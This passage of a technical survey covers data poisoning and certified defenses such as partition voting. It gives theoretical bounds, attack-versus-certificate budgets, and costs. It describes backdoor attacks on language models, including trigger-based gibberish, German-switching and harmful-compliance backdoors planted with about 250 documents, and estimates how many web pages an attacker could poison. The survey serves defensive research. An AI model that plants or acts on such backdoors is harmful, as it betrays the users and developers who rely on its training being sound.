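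Coin tosses show why this works. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of 4,900 or fewer heads is about 2%. But a typical sequence has about 5,000 heads, so changing 100 tosses is enough to bring it down to 4,900, and changing 200 is enough for about 98% of sequences. Training sets behave the same way. If an unlucky draw of clean data would make the model misclassify the truck, nearly every other draw is about $\sqrt{N}$ replacements away from an unlucky one. For 50,000 images, by a standard inequality, about 480 replacements are enough to raise the chance of an error from 10% to 90%.

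The theorem gives no useful attack on inputs that the learner classifies correctly on practically every draw of clean data. It also proves only that the right replacements exist, not how to find them efficiently. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) uses the same phenomenon, concentration of measure, to give polynomial-time attacks that change the test input.

### A fixed share of poisoned data

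Gao and colleagues ask whether a learner's error still falls to zero as the training set grows if an attacker replaces $b$ of the $N$ examples. They assume that some rule in a fixed class, such as all flat boundaries between two labels, classifies the clean data perfectly. The attacker knows the test input, the training set and the learner's random choices.

If $b$ grows more slowly than $N$, the answer is yes, and the predictions come with certificates. The learner splits the data into about $\sqrt{bN}$ parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote. With a million examples and 100 poisons, that makes 10,000 parts of 100 examples, and the attacker can reach at most 1% of the parts. If the attacker doesn't know the learner's random choices, training one model on a random sample of 100 examples is enough, because the sample has at most a 1% chance of containing a poison. This method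 is simpler but gives no certificates.

Gao and colleagues proved that when an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, however small, the error on targeted inputs can approach 100%. In their example, the points with positive labels lie on a circle above the origin and the points with negative labels lie on a matching circle below it. The attacker flips the labels on a short arc around the target and on the opposite arc of the other circle. A plane through the origin, tilted by about 45 degrees, fits the altered data perfectly. A learner that would find this plane from clean data labeled by it has to find it here too, and so gets the target wrong.

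This result applies to learners whose error vanishes with enough clean data. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) presents a learner without that property. If the attacker may replace a share $\eta$ of the examples, the learner splits the training set into about seven parts for every poisoned example, trains a model on each part, and takes a vote, so the attacker reaches at most about a seventh of the parts. With 1% poison, each part has about 14 examples, however large the training set is. Models trained on so few examples don't pick up a detail as fine as the flipped arc, but this protection leaves an error that more data doesn't remove.

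That error is at most a constant times $d\eta$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Every learner has error of at least another constant times $d\eta$ on the hardest data, even if the attacker doesn't know the learner's random choices. The learner that achieves the upper bound is deterministic, so knowing how it works doesn't help the attacker, and it can certify most of its predictions against about $\eta N$ replaced examples.

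### When no rule is perfect

Hanneke and colleagues proved that when labels are noisy, an attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least twice the error of the best rule. For example, suppose a learner sees many tosses of a nearly fair coin and has to predict one more toss, which the attacker already knows. The best possible error is about 50%. But the tosses are so evenly split that changing a few can reverse the majority, so the attacker can cause a learner that predicts the majority outcome to be wrong almost every time.

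A learner can make such an attack unlikely to succeed by choosing its threshold at random. Suppose the attacker can change 1% of the tosses, and the learner predicts "heads" if the share of heads exceeds a threshold drawn uniformly between 40% and 60%. The attacker can change the prediction from "heads" to "tails" only if the threshold is within one percentage point below the original share, which has a probability of at most 5%. The same bound holds for changing "tails" to "heads". Knowing the threshold doesn't help the attacker, because the coin's bias was fixed before the learner drew the threshold.

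*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that randomized learners can keep the extra error to about $\sqrt{d\eta}$ for any class of rules, and that no learner can do better by more than logarithmic factors. The attacker knows the training set and the test input with its label, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker also sees the learner's random choices. The guarantee limits the average error but doesn't certify single predictions.

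These rates have a simple interpretation when set beside the best error that a learner can reach with clean data.

| Labels | Error with $n$ clean examples | Error with a share $\eta$ poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect rule exists | about $d/n$ | about $d\eta$ |
| Noisy | best rule's error plus about $\sqrt{d/n}$ | best rule's error plus about $\sqrt{d\eta}$ |

In both rows, a learner with poisoned data can do about as well as one with $1/\eta$ clean examples. If an attacker controls 1% of the training set, that is 100 clean examples, even if the set has a billion. This is a proved form of the idea behind the lethal dose conjecture. But it describes the hardest data for a whole class of rules, while the conjecture is about every individual task, and the 51% coin shows that a particular task can be much safer.

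### Guaranteeing a correct answer

Balcan and colleagues again let the attacker know the test input and change up to a share $\eta$ of the examples, but their theorems guarantee that the answer is correct. They assume that some rule in a fixed class labels all the clean data correctly, so that rule makes errors on at most a share $\eta$ of the data the learner receives. If all the rules in the class that meet this error limit agree on the test input, their answer must be right.

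For two labels, the developer can check this with two training runs. The first adds so many copies of the test input labeled "truck" that the trained rule has to answer "truck", and the second does the same with "bird". If the "truck" rule makes errors on 0.2% of the original data and the "bird" rule on 3%, the answer is "truck", guaranteed against any attacker who changed less than 3% of the data. This requires a training procedure that always finds the rule with the fewest errors, which is available for some classes of rules but not for neural networks.

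Balcan and colleagues also proved that no learner can guarantee more. Suppose two rules disagree on a share $2\eta$ of the training data and on the test input. If the attacker relabels half of the disputed examples, the labels disagree with each rule on the same number of examples, so the learner can't know which rule is the true one.

The number of inputs this leaves depends on the data. For flat boundaries and points spread evenly over a ball in $d$ dimensions, the disputed share is at most $\pi\sqrt{d}$ times slightly more than $2\eta$. With nine dimensions, 1% poison and plenty of data, the learner can guarantee over 80% of its answers. With the same share of poison and 3,072 dimensions, the number of color values in a CIFAR-10 image, the bound on the disputed share exceeds 100%, so it is vacuous.

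### What a constant factor hides

Most of these results hold only up to a constant factor, which can determine whether a defense is useful. In the matching task with ten labels and 50,000 examples, a developer could give each base model a single image and have it abstain unless that image shows the same thing as the test image. If the test image shows a truck, "truck" would get about 5,000 votes and the other labels none, so DPA would certify about 2,500 insertions or deletions. The attack that defeats every learner relabels 10,000 images, which counts as 20,000 insertions or deletions because each relabeling is one deletion and one insertion. Both figures are consistent with the conjecture, although the second is eight times the first.

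For CIFAR-10, the conjecture is compatible with a limit of ten times DPA's median radius (90) or a hundred times (900), so it doesn't settle how far above the 75-image backdoor attack a defense could reach. All the gains from tighter vote counting also fall within the conjecture's constant factor.

The learning theorems have the same problem. Hanneke and colleagues report a large gap between the constants in their upper and lower limits on the error, and the lower limit never exceeds 1%. With two labels, a VC dimension $d$ of 10 and a poisoned fraction $\eta$ of 1%, $d\eta$ is 10%. If the constant in the upper limit were 5, the limit would be 50%, which is no better than guessing.

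A limit on the best possible defense is also a poor guide to ordinary training, which may fail with far fewer poisoned examples. The conjectured limit grows in proportion to the training set, but some of the attacks in the next section needed a nearly constant number of poisoned examples as the training set grew.

### One model against its own ensemble

Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that a single model trained on all the data certified more than an ensemble of the same kind of model. This seems to contradict the claim that DPA is optimal, but the two results differ in three ways.

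The gap is small enough to be a constant factor. On CIFAR-10, the single model's certificates covered up to 1,000 flipped labels, twice the most that 1,000 votes can certify. SS-DPA's base models, which used the same image features, were 76% accurate with 50 labels each. If $n$ is around 50, $N/n$ is around 1,000, so the single model's result is close to the conjectured limit.

The attackers also differ. The conjecture allows insertions and deletions, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues allowed only label flips. A defense may well withstand more poisoning from this weaker attacker.

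Under the conjecture, DPA is nearly optimal only when it uses the learner that needs the least data. The ensembles in this comparison used the same strongly regularized models as the single classifier, and such models do poorly with few labels.

A real conflict with the conjecture could come from cases like the coin, where each training example is weak evidence. One vote over all the examples can then withstand far more poisoning than a vote among models trained on large parts of the data, and the gap grows with the size of the parts. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that the single model outperformed the ensemble with both smoothed linear regression and wide networks, so the effect isn't limited to one learner. But their experiments used training sets of fixed size, and a conflict with the conjecture would require a gap that keeps widening as the data grows, even when the ensemble uses the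 best learner for its partitions.

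## Attack experiments: how much poison is needed and how much is certified

An attack experiment limits what anyone can prove about one model, unlike a theorem, which limits every defense. If a certificate protects a prediction against nine inserted images and an attack changes that prediction by inserting 75, the true radius, meaning the most insertions the prediction can withstand, is between 9 and 74. An attack that succeeds with fewer images lowers the upper limit, and a tighter proof raises the lower one. A failed attack changes neither limit, because a different attack with the same number of images might succeed.

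An attack's success rate also limits the certified radius. If one set of poisoned images changes the model's answers for more than half of the stamped test pictures, the median certified radius for those pictures is below the attack's budget.

A certificate gives a lower limit on how much poison a model can withstand, and a successful attack on the same model gives an upper limit. However, most published attacks target a single undefended network, while most certificates apply to an ensemble. Comparing them shows whether the certified amounts of poison are as large as those attackers use, but not how much the ensemble would withstand.

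### Attack and certified budgets on CIFAR-10

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues re-created four published attacks as closely as they could in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), and ran 100 random trials of each. Two were backdoor attacks, including the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues. The other two had no trigger and aimed to make the network misclassify one image chosen in advance.

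The next experiment tested six attacks under the same conditions. The attacker could alter 500 of the 50,000 training images, changing each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The victim trained a network from scratch with a standard recipe. The results are averages over three network designs, and the attacker had only one of them when preparing the poison.

The table compares these attacks with the certificates from earlier sections. An altered image counts as two changes, so the numbers in the third column halve if the attacker adds the images instead.

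| Attack or certificate | Budget | In insertions or deletions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch and wrong label (Turner and colleagues) | 75 images | 150 | very effective |
| Patch on distorted images, correct label (Turner and colleagues) | 75 images | 150 | succeeds more than half the time for half of the classes |
| Clean-label backdoor, re-created | 500 images | 1,000 | succeeds in 86% of trials |
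| Hidden-trigger backdoor, re-created, last layer retrained | 800 images | 1,600 | succeeds in 69% of trials |
| Feature collision, one target image, pretrained network | 50 images | 100 | succeeds in 92% of trials |
| Convex polytope, one target image, last layer retrained on 500 images | 5 images | 10 | succeeds in 88% of trials |
| Common benchmark, strongest attack (Witches' Brew, one target image) | 500 images | 1,000 | succeeds in 26% of trials |
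| Common benchmark, the other five attacks | 500 images | 1,000 | succeed in 1% to 3% of trials |
| DPA certificate, 50 partitions | 4 images | 9 | covers half of the test images |
| DPA certificate, 250 partitions | 25 images | 50 | covers 13.6% of the test images |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off, 250 partitions | 25 images | 50 | covers 20.5% of the test images |
| SS-DPA certificate, 1,000 partitions | 392 flipped labels | not comparable | covers half of the test images, if the images are clean |

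The median DPA certificate is about 8 times too small to cover the 75-image attack if the attacker adds the images, and about 17 times too small if the attacker alters existing ones. The certificate doesn't apply to the five-image attack, even though five is close to the certified budget, because that attack poisons a set of only 500 images and the certificate is for an ensemble trained on 50,000.

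In the benchmark, by contrast, five of the six attacks almost always failed against ordinary undefended networks, even with 500 poisoned images, more than 50 times the median certified budget. Published success rates depend heavily on how the victim network is trained. When Schwarzschild and colleagues used standard preprocessing and a standard optimizer, the success rate of the clean-label backdoor fell from 86% to 1%, and that of the hidden-trigger backdoor from 69% to 11%. But the benchmark leaves out the simple attack with wrong labels, which needs only 75 images.

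Percentages are a poor way to compare these budgets, because an attack's success at a fixed percentage can depend on the size of the training set. In another test, Schwarzschild and colleagues poisoned 1% of training sets of different sizes. The clean-label backdoor succeeded 4% of the time with 100 poisoned images among 10,000, and 92% of the time with 500 among 50,000. The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% with 5 poisoned images among 500 to 26% with 500 among 50,000.

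### Where the gap comes from

A wide gap between attacks and certificates has three possible explanations. Researchers may not have tried the strongest attacks. The proof may be too pessimistic in assuming that one poisoned example controls a base model's vote. Or the ensemble may be fragile because each of its models learned from too little data.

Wang and Feizi's black-square attacks on DPA ensembles for small-image ImageNet help separate these, because the attack and the certificate apply to the same model. The attacker stamped random training images with a black square, either 16×16 pixels or a single pixel, and relabeled them. The table gives the share of stamped test images that received the target label.

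| Altered images | Average per base model (16 partitions) | Large square, one model | Large square, vote of 16 | Single pixel, one model | Single pixel, vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 85.2% | 56.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 384 | 24 | 98.3% | 97.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1,281 | 80 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 3,843 | 240 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 80.9% | 2.1% |

The large square changed most of the 16-model vote's answers when 64 training images were altered, which counts as 128 insertions or deletions. So the true radius for a typical image with that square is below 128, while a vote of 16 models can certify a radius of at most eight.

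The ensemble's vote resisted 3,843 poisoned images when the trigger was a single pixel, but 64 were enough to defeat it when the trigger was a large square, so testing only the pixel would have made the defense look much stronger than it is. Even the large-square attack is crude, because it picks its images at random, uses the same poison against all 50,000 test images and doesn't target particular partitions. A better attack would probably need fewer images, but these results don't show how many fewer.

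The worst-case assumption is that one poisoned image is enough to control a base model. When 64 poisoned images land in 16 partitions at random, nearly every partition gets at least one, so under this assumption the attack would have succeeded on almost every test image. It failed on 43% of them, so it usually takes several poisoned images to corrupt a base model trained on 80,000 images. The assumption is probably much closer to the truth for the 250 partitions of CIFAR-10, which have only 200 images each. The exact counts of label flips by Mohgaonkar and colleagues also support this.

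The 16-model vote was right on only 18.3% of clean images, compared with 52.5% for a single model. When votes scatter over 1,000 labels, an attacker who controls a few models can change the winning label, so many of these predictions really are fragile. The 250-partition ensembles for CIFAR-10 are also inaccurate. A learner that needs less data can improve their accuracy, but a tighter proof can't.

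Much of the gap comes from the proof when the ensemble has a few large models. The loss of accuracy probably matters more when it has hundreds of small ones, though Wang and Feizi did not attack ensembles of that size.

Voting also helped well beyond the certified radius, even when every base model saw poison. With 3,843 altered images, 0.3% of each base model's training data was poisoned, the same share as for the single model. But each base model saw only about 240 poisoned images, too few to teach it the single-pixel trigger. Wang and Feizi use the term "poisoning overfitting" for this weakening of attacks when the training set shrinks and the poisoned percentage stays the same. Voting can therefore blunt an attack that needs a certain number of poisoned examples, but not one that needs only a certain share. This may also partly explain why Ghitu and Wicker's vote of 20 language models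 resisted a backdoor in a tenth of the data.

### A near-constant number of documents

For language models, the success of an attack seems to depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. With three runs of every combination, this made 72 models.

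Souly and colleagues built each poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor makes the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured its effect by the increase in perplexity, which is higher for less probable text. An increase of 50 after the trigger means that the text is visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens of the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of those of the largest.

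Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, not their share. In the other, they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

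These backdoors are simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether they survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Harder behaviors may take more poison. One test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data of a 600-million-parameter model, about 30 times the share that 250 documents made up of the training data of a model that size. The model produced the attacker's payload in 3.1% of attempts after pre-training, and in 1.3% to 3.4% after the later training stages.

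### Why this does not contradict a growing tolerable dose

The lethal dose conjecture is about the best possible defense, but the models in these experiments had no defense. An undefended model of any size can be backdoored with 250 poisoned documents, while a defended one can withstand more of them as the training data grows.

A rough calculation shows how both can be true. The largest model's 260 billion training tokens could be split into 21 parts of 12 billion, each enough to train one 600-million-parameter model. If 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor each model but 100 are not, an attacker who knows which part each document will go into needs between about 1,100 and 2,750 documents to corrupt 11 of the 21 models. With ten times as much text, there would be ten times as many models, and the attacker would need about ten times as many documents.

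This estimate applies only to the gibberish attack and has no proof. DPA's certificate for 21 votes covers at most ten inserted documents. The developer would also have 21 small models instead of one large one, and voting on generated text has the problems described in the section on language models.

### Whether attackers can reach these numbers

An attacker can probably get 250 documents into a training set. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 study of web-scale poisoning by Carlini and others, who estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. Those tokens would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for pre-training language models. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.27% is about 700 million tokens. That is more than 400,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used, or over 1,600 times the number their backdoor needed.

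Images are harder to supply in bulk, but an attacker doesn't need many. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each website. The largest source for each class supplied between 5 and 14. If the same shares held for a class of 5,000 images, one website would supply 250 to 700, at least twice the maximum that a vote of 250 models can certify against. They point out that 10% of one class is only 0.01% of a dataset with 1,000 classes. For ImageNet, that is still about 128 images.

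### When more clean data helps the attacker

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poison that does almost nothing alone but plants a backdoor once the developer adds clean data. The danger can therefore depend on the rest of the data as well as on the number of poisoned examples.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German, and a copy of the original model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Fine-tuning on 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German answers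 at most 4% of the time.

Their explanation is that the poisoned lists leave open what the German goes with. Every example contains both the number task and the name, and training finds it easier to attach the behavior to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the German, which leaves only the name. In a simple regression model, the share of the behavior that appears after the trigger is

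$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ give the strength of the penalty against attaching the behavior to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ and a perfect match, 5,000 poisoned examples give $L = 3\%$ without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples. The formula also requires a minimum number of poisoned examples however much clean data there is, and in the experiment this was about 500.

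The effect also occurs outside language models. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, labeled them all "7", and fine-tuned a small classifier on them together with clean digits 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier then labeled 9.8% of patched test images of those last four digits as "7", although the attacker had poisoned none of those digits. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more clean images of the other four digits lowered it to 6.2%.

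Certificates remain valid, but if a developer adds clean data after computing a certificate, that certificate doesn't apply to the larger set. The result of an attack experiment doesn't carry over either. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone may wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

The German lists raise another problem for budgets that count examples. Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote. If the first model has an unwanted trait, every example it wrote may carry that trait, and a certificate against nine or even 500 poisoned examples doesn't help. Reading the examples doesn't help either, because they are only numbers. This kind of transfer is limited because it depends on both models starting from the same weights, but the digit experiment needed no second model.

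### Limiting when the attacker acts

Because an attacker who can add one page to the web can often add a thousand, Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit the attack in time but not in the number of poisoned examples. They assume that every example has a date the attacker can't forge, such as the day a website published it or the day the developer first saw it. The attacker can still choose when to post, and can block a genuine example and post it again later.

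An attack's earliness is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last. If an attack runs through October and November and data collection stops at the end of December, its earliness is three months and its duration is two.

Their defense, temporal aggregation, is vote counting with time periods as partitions. Each month, the developer trains one model on the data of the latest $n$ months, and the latest $k$ models vote. If the attack began at most $\tau$ months ago, only the newest $\tau$ models can have changed. Let $v_c$ be the number of votes for the winning label $c$ among the older models, and $v_{c'}$ the number for a rival. For $\tau$ up to $k$, the answer is safe if, for every rival,

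$$v_c \ge v_{c'} + \tau + \mathbb{1}[c' < c].$$

To certify a duration, the developer makes the same comparison for every possible starting month. If each model trains on $n$ months of data, an attack that lasts $\tau$ months can reach $\tau + n - 1$ models in a row, so a larger $n$ weakens the guarantee.

Suppose 24 models, each trained on a different month of news, classify a headline. Eighteen answer "politics", six answer "world news", and "politics" wins ties. If the six "world news" models are the oldest, the answer withstands any attack that began in the last six months. If they are the newest, it withstands any attack that began in the last 12 months, because poisoning the six newest models gains the attacker no votes. The certified duration is six months in both cases, since an attacker free to choose the dates would poison only months whose models vote "politics".

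Wang and Feizi tested the defense on 191,939 dated HuffPost headlines in 41 categories from 2012 to 2017. They tested on each month's headlines, using models trained on earlier months. A single model trained on only the latest month was right 54.1% of the time, compared with 53.2% for one trained on the latest 12. Splitting the data by month reduces accuracy only slightly here because the news changes quickly. With 24 one-month models, a sizable share of predictions provably withstood attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months, however many headlines the attacker planted.

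The models shared a pretrained network that turned headlines into features, and the time-based guarantee assumes that this network is clean. The guarantee also fails if an attacker plants a few headlines every month for two years, because the poison then reaches all 24 models. Since each headline belongs to one month, the same vote also gives an ordinary certificate, so a developer who uses one-month models can limit the attacker either by time or by the number of headlines inserted and deleted.

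## What certificates cost and whether anyone uses them

Most certified defenses train many models, but the compute required is manageable on small datasets. The table lists the times researchers reported.

| Method | Task | Models | Reported training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | CIFAR-10 | 250 | about 3 hours on one graphics card |
| Finite Aggregation | CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | about 47 hours on one graphics card |
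| Image noise with denoising | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | about 41 hours on one graphics card |
| Targeted Partition Aggregation | choosing a tool | 500 | under 2 hours on one graphics card |
| Abstract Gradient Training | several | 1 | less than twice ordinary training |

The number of models is a poor guide to computing time. With a very fast training recipe, Hong and colleagues needed less time for 10,000 denoised models, each trained on all 50,000 images, than Finite Aggregation needed for 4,000 models, each trained on about 200.

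On larger datasets, the compute needed depends more on how many times the developer has to go through the data. DPA gives each example to only one model, so training every model for one pass goes through the dataset once. Bagging also takes little compute when the samples are small. With 1,000 models and 100 MNIST images each, one pass for every model processes fewer images than two passes through the training set. Methods that add noise to the whole training set need a full training run for every model. Wang and Feizi took 5.3 hours to train one network on the small-image version of ImageNet, so training 1,000 noisy versions would take about 220 days on the same card.

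Exact checks move much of the computation to prediction time. Antidote averaged about 800 seconds per grayscale digit, and EnsembleCert took almost two minutes per CIFAR-10 image with 500 partitions.

### Partition voting on ImageNet

A vote of $k$ models normally takes $k$ times as long as a prediction by one. Wang and Feizi reasoned that a network that learns from less data can be smaller, so they made each base model narrower. A layer's width is the number of features it computes, and the work in most layers grows with the square of the width. If each of $k$ networks has width $w/\sqrt{k}$, the total work is

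$$k \cdot \left(\frac{w}{\sqrt{k}}\right)^2 = w^2,$$

which is the same as for one network of width $w$. They tested this on the 1.28 million small ImageNet images, using one graphics card. The radius in the table counts insertions or deletions.

| Partitions | Largest possible radius | Training time, all models | Time to classify 50,000 images | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote |
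|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary model) | 0 | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 3.7 hours | 26.6 seconds | 32.9% | 35.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 3.3 hours | 29.9 seconds | 24.0% | 32.1% |
| 7 | 3 | 3.0 hours | 44.7 seconds | 18.6% | 26.0% |
| 9 | 4 | 2.9 hours | 56.0 seconds | 15.4% | 23.6% |
| 16 | 8 | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds | 10.9% | 18.3% |

Training an ensemble took less time than training the single model, but predicting with 16 narrow models took 5.7 times as long as with one wide model. The slowdown comes partly from the final layer, which computes a score for each of the 1,000 classes. The work in that layer grows in proportion to the network's width, not the square of the width, so 16 networks a quarter as wide do four times as much work there. The slowdown should be smaller on tasks with fewer classes. Even with 16 models, prediction took under two milliseconds per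 image.

The main drawback is lower accuracy. With three partitions, the vote can certify robustness to at most one inserted image, yet it is 17 points less accurate than the single model. Little of this loss comes from using narrower networks. A half-width network was right 50.7% of the time when trained on all the data, but only 24.0% of the time when trained on a quarter of it.

Wang and Feizi suggest estimating how many partitions a developer can use by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples a single model needs to reach the desired accuracy. They call the result the data-to-complexity ratio. On ImageNet, one model trained on a third of the images is 32.9% accurate, so a developer who wants 50% from each model can't use three partitions. The test takes little compute, because training one of 16 base models takes about 0.2 hours and training all of them takes 2.9.

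This estimate can be much too pessimistic, as on MNIST, where DPA's vote was far more accurate than its base models. It works better on ImageNet, where voting added only three to eight points to the base models' accuracy.

Wang and Feizi also tried an easier version of the task, in which an answer counts as right if the correct label is among 100 guesses. The single model was right on 97.0% of images and the vote of 16 on 83.2%. They see this as a sign that partition voting could suit datasets of millions of images if the classes are broad. But a list of 100 labels is too long to act on, so a test with broad classes would be better evidence.

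### Waiting for 500 models

The delay is much worse for language models. In the tool-calling experiment by Ghitu and Wicker, the model without fine-tuning answered in 0.3 seconds. Running the 500 fine-tuned models one after another on a single graphics card took 150 seconds per answer. Running them in parallel would bring this back to 0.3 seconds, but every call would still use 500 times as much computation.

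Partial fine-tuning reduces the amount of computation. Ghitu and Wicker froze the first 13 of the model's 16 layers and trained only the last three on each part of the data, so all 500 models share the frozen layers, which run only once. That takes $13 + 500 \times 3 = 1{,}513$ layer computations instead of 8,000, about 5.3 times fewer. The measured speedup was up to 5.9 times, which brings the delay on one card down to about 25 seconds. But the certificates got smaller, and the ensemble chose the right tool less often.

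Longer answers are harder to speed up, because the models' votes must be combined after every token before any model can continue. Ghitu and Wicker consider the hardware needed for 500 models infeasible for real-time responses. Using fewer models shrinks the guarantee proportionally.

### The arithmetic for pre-training

Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tried. To certify a prediction against 250 inserted documents, a developer needs a lead of about 500 votes, which requires at least 500 models that all agree. The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that text 500 ways leaves 520 million tokens for each model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, less than a twentieth of the size of the smallest model in the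 experiments.

Assuming unanimous votes is also optimistic. The table shows how the size of each model shrinks when the models disagree or when the attacker edits existing pages, since each edited page counts as two changes.

| Attack to cover | Vote between the top two answers | Models needed | Tokens per model | Parameters per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 inserted documents | unanimous | 500 | 520 million | 26 million |
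| 250 inserted documents | 90% to 10% | 625 | 416 million | 21 million |
| 250 inserted documents | 60% to 40% | 2,500 | 104 million | 5 million |
| 250 edited documents | unanimous | 1,000 | 260 million | 13 million |

More training text would help, but the ensemble would still be far behind a single model trained on all of it. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. Splitting that text among 500 models would give each one 22 billion tokens, enough for about 1.1 billion parameters.

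The obstacle here is that each of the 500 small models would be far less capable than the large one, not that they would need too much computation. If training computation grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, training all 500 takes 1/500 of the computation needed for the large model. A prediction would use the same 13 billion parameters in total.

The obstacles from earlier sections also remain. Starting all the voters from one pre-trained model would make them more capable but expose them all to any poison in it, and votes on open-ended text are split among different wordings. Training is harder to repeat exactly when a run is spread over many machines.

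### What official guidance recommends

Official advice on poisoning mostly concerns where the data comes from. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies, tells developers to check downloads against cryptographic hashes, track the origin of data and filter out anomalies. It also recommends "formal certification" by suppliers, meaning an assurance that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data rather than a mathematical proof.

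The agencies also advise combining several distinct models, since malicious inputs may affect only some of them. DPA uses the same idea, but its proof depends on training each model on separate data, which the advice doesn't mention.

The software security organization OWASP lists ten measures for language models in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025), such as vetting data vendors, keeping versions of datasets and watching the training loss for signs of poisoning. None of the ten is a certified defense. OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends a method closer to one, which is to split the training set at random, train a model on each part and ignore any model whose output deviates from the others. A developer who already does this for a classifier could get DPA's certificate with modest changes: assigning each example by a fixed hash, making training repeatable and counting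 the votes.

Attack experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues suggest that adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples may not help and can even strengthen a backdoor, although both *AI Data Security* and OWASP recommend it. Training on clean data after the poisoned data did slowly weaken one backdoor.

NIST's list of defenses against backdoor poisoning includes the certified defenses BagFlip, DPA, Finite Aggregation and FCert, alongside data filtering, trigger reconstruction and inspection of the finished model. The entry describes how the methods work but not their costs or how many poisoned examples they cover. NIST adds that most of the listed defenses were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers.

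NIST says the defenses against poisoning in generative AI largely overlap with those for classifiers. It describes hash checks on web downloads, data filtering, searching a model for backdoor features, and designing applications so that an untrustworthy model can do little harm. It does not name a certified defense there.

None of these passages on ensembles and certified defenses mentions a deployed system that issues poisoning certificates. That is weak evidence about practice, because the guides give advice and do not survey what companies do. Developers' accounts of how they train their models, such as the system cards published with new releases, would be better evidence.

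The published certificates come from research experiments, often on small datasets. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, from 2026, still uses MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ghitu and Wicker sketch a hypothetical product, an assistant that proposes a bank transfer and marks each part of the call with the number of training examples an attacker would have to change. It shows insecure details in red so that the user can check them by hand.

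### Where a certificate could be worth the cost now

Certifying a classifier is probably most practical when its developer trusts the inputs but not the labels. The voters can then share one feature network, as in SS-DPA, and differ only in a small final layer. If that layer has 512 inputs and ten outputs, 1,000 such layers take about 5 million multiplications, which adds little to the work of a typical image network. SS-DPA's results on CIFAR-10 showed that the loss of accuracy can also be small.

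Malware detection has a stronger need for certified defenses, but it is a harder case. NIST explains that attackers can submit files to the threat intelligence platforms that supply training data, where antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine the labels. It also reports that some data filters fail against backdoors planted this way with correct labels. Voting defenses suit malware detection in some ways, because the models choose between only two answers and many scans can wait a few seconds. PECAN also resisted one attack on malware detectors well in tests. But an attacker who can submit ten files can often submit thousands, so a certificate against 100 inserted files protects a detector only if the developer also limits how many files each source can contribute and attackers can't easily pose as many sources.

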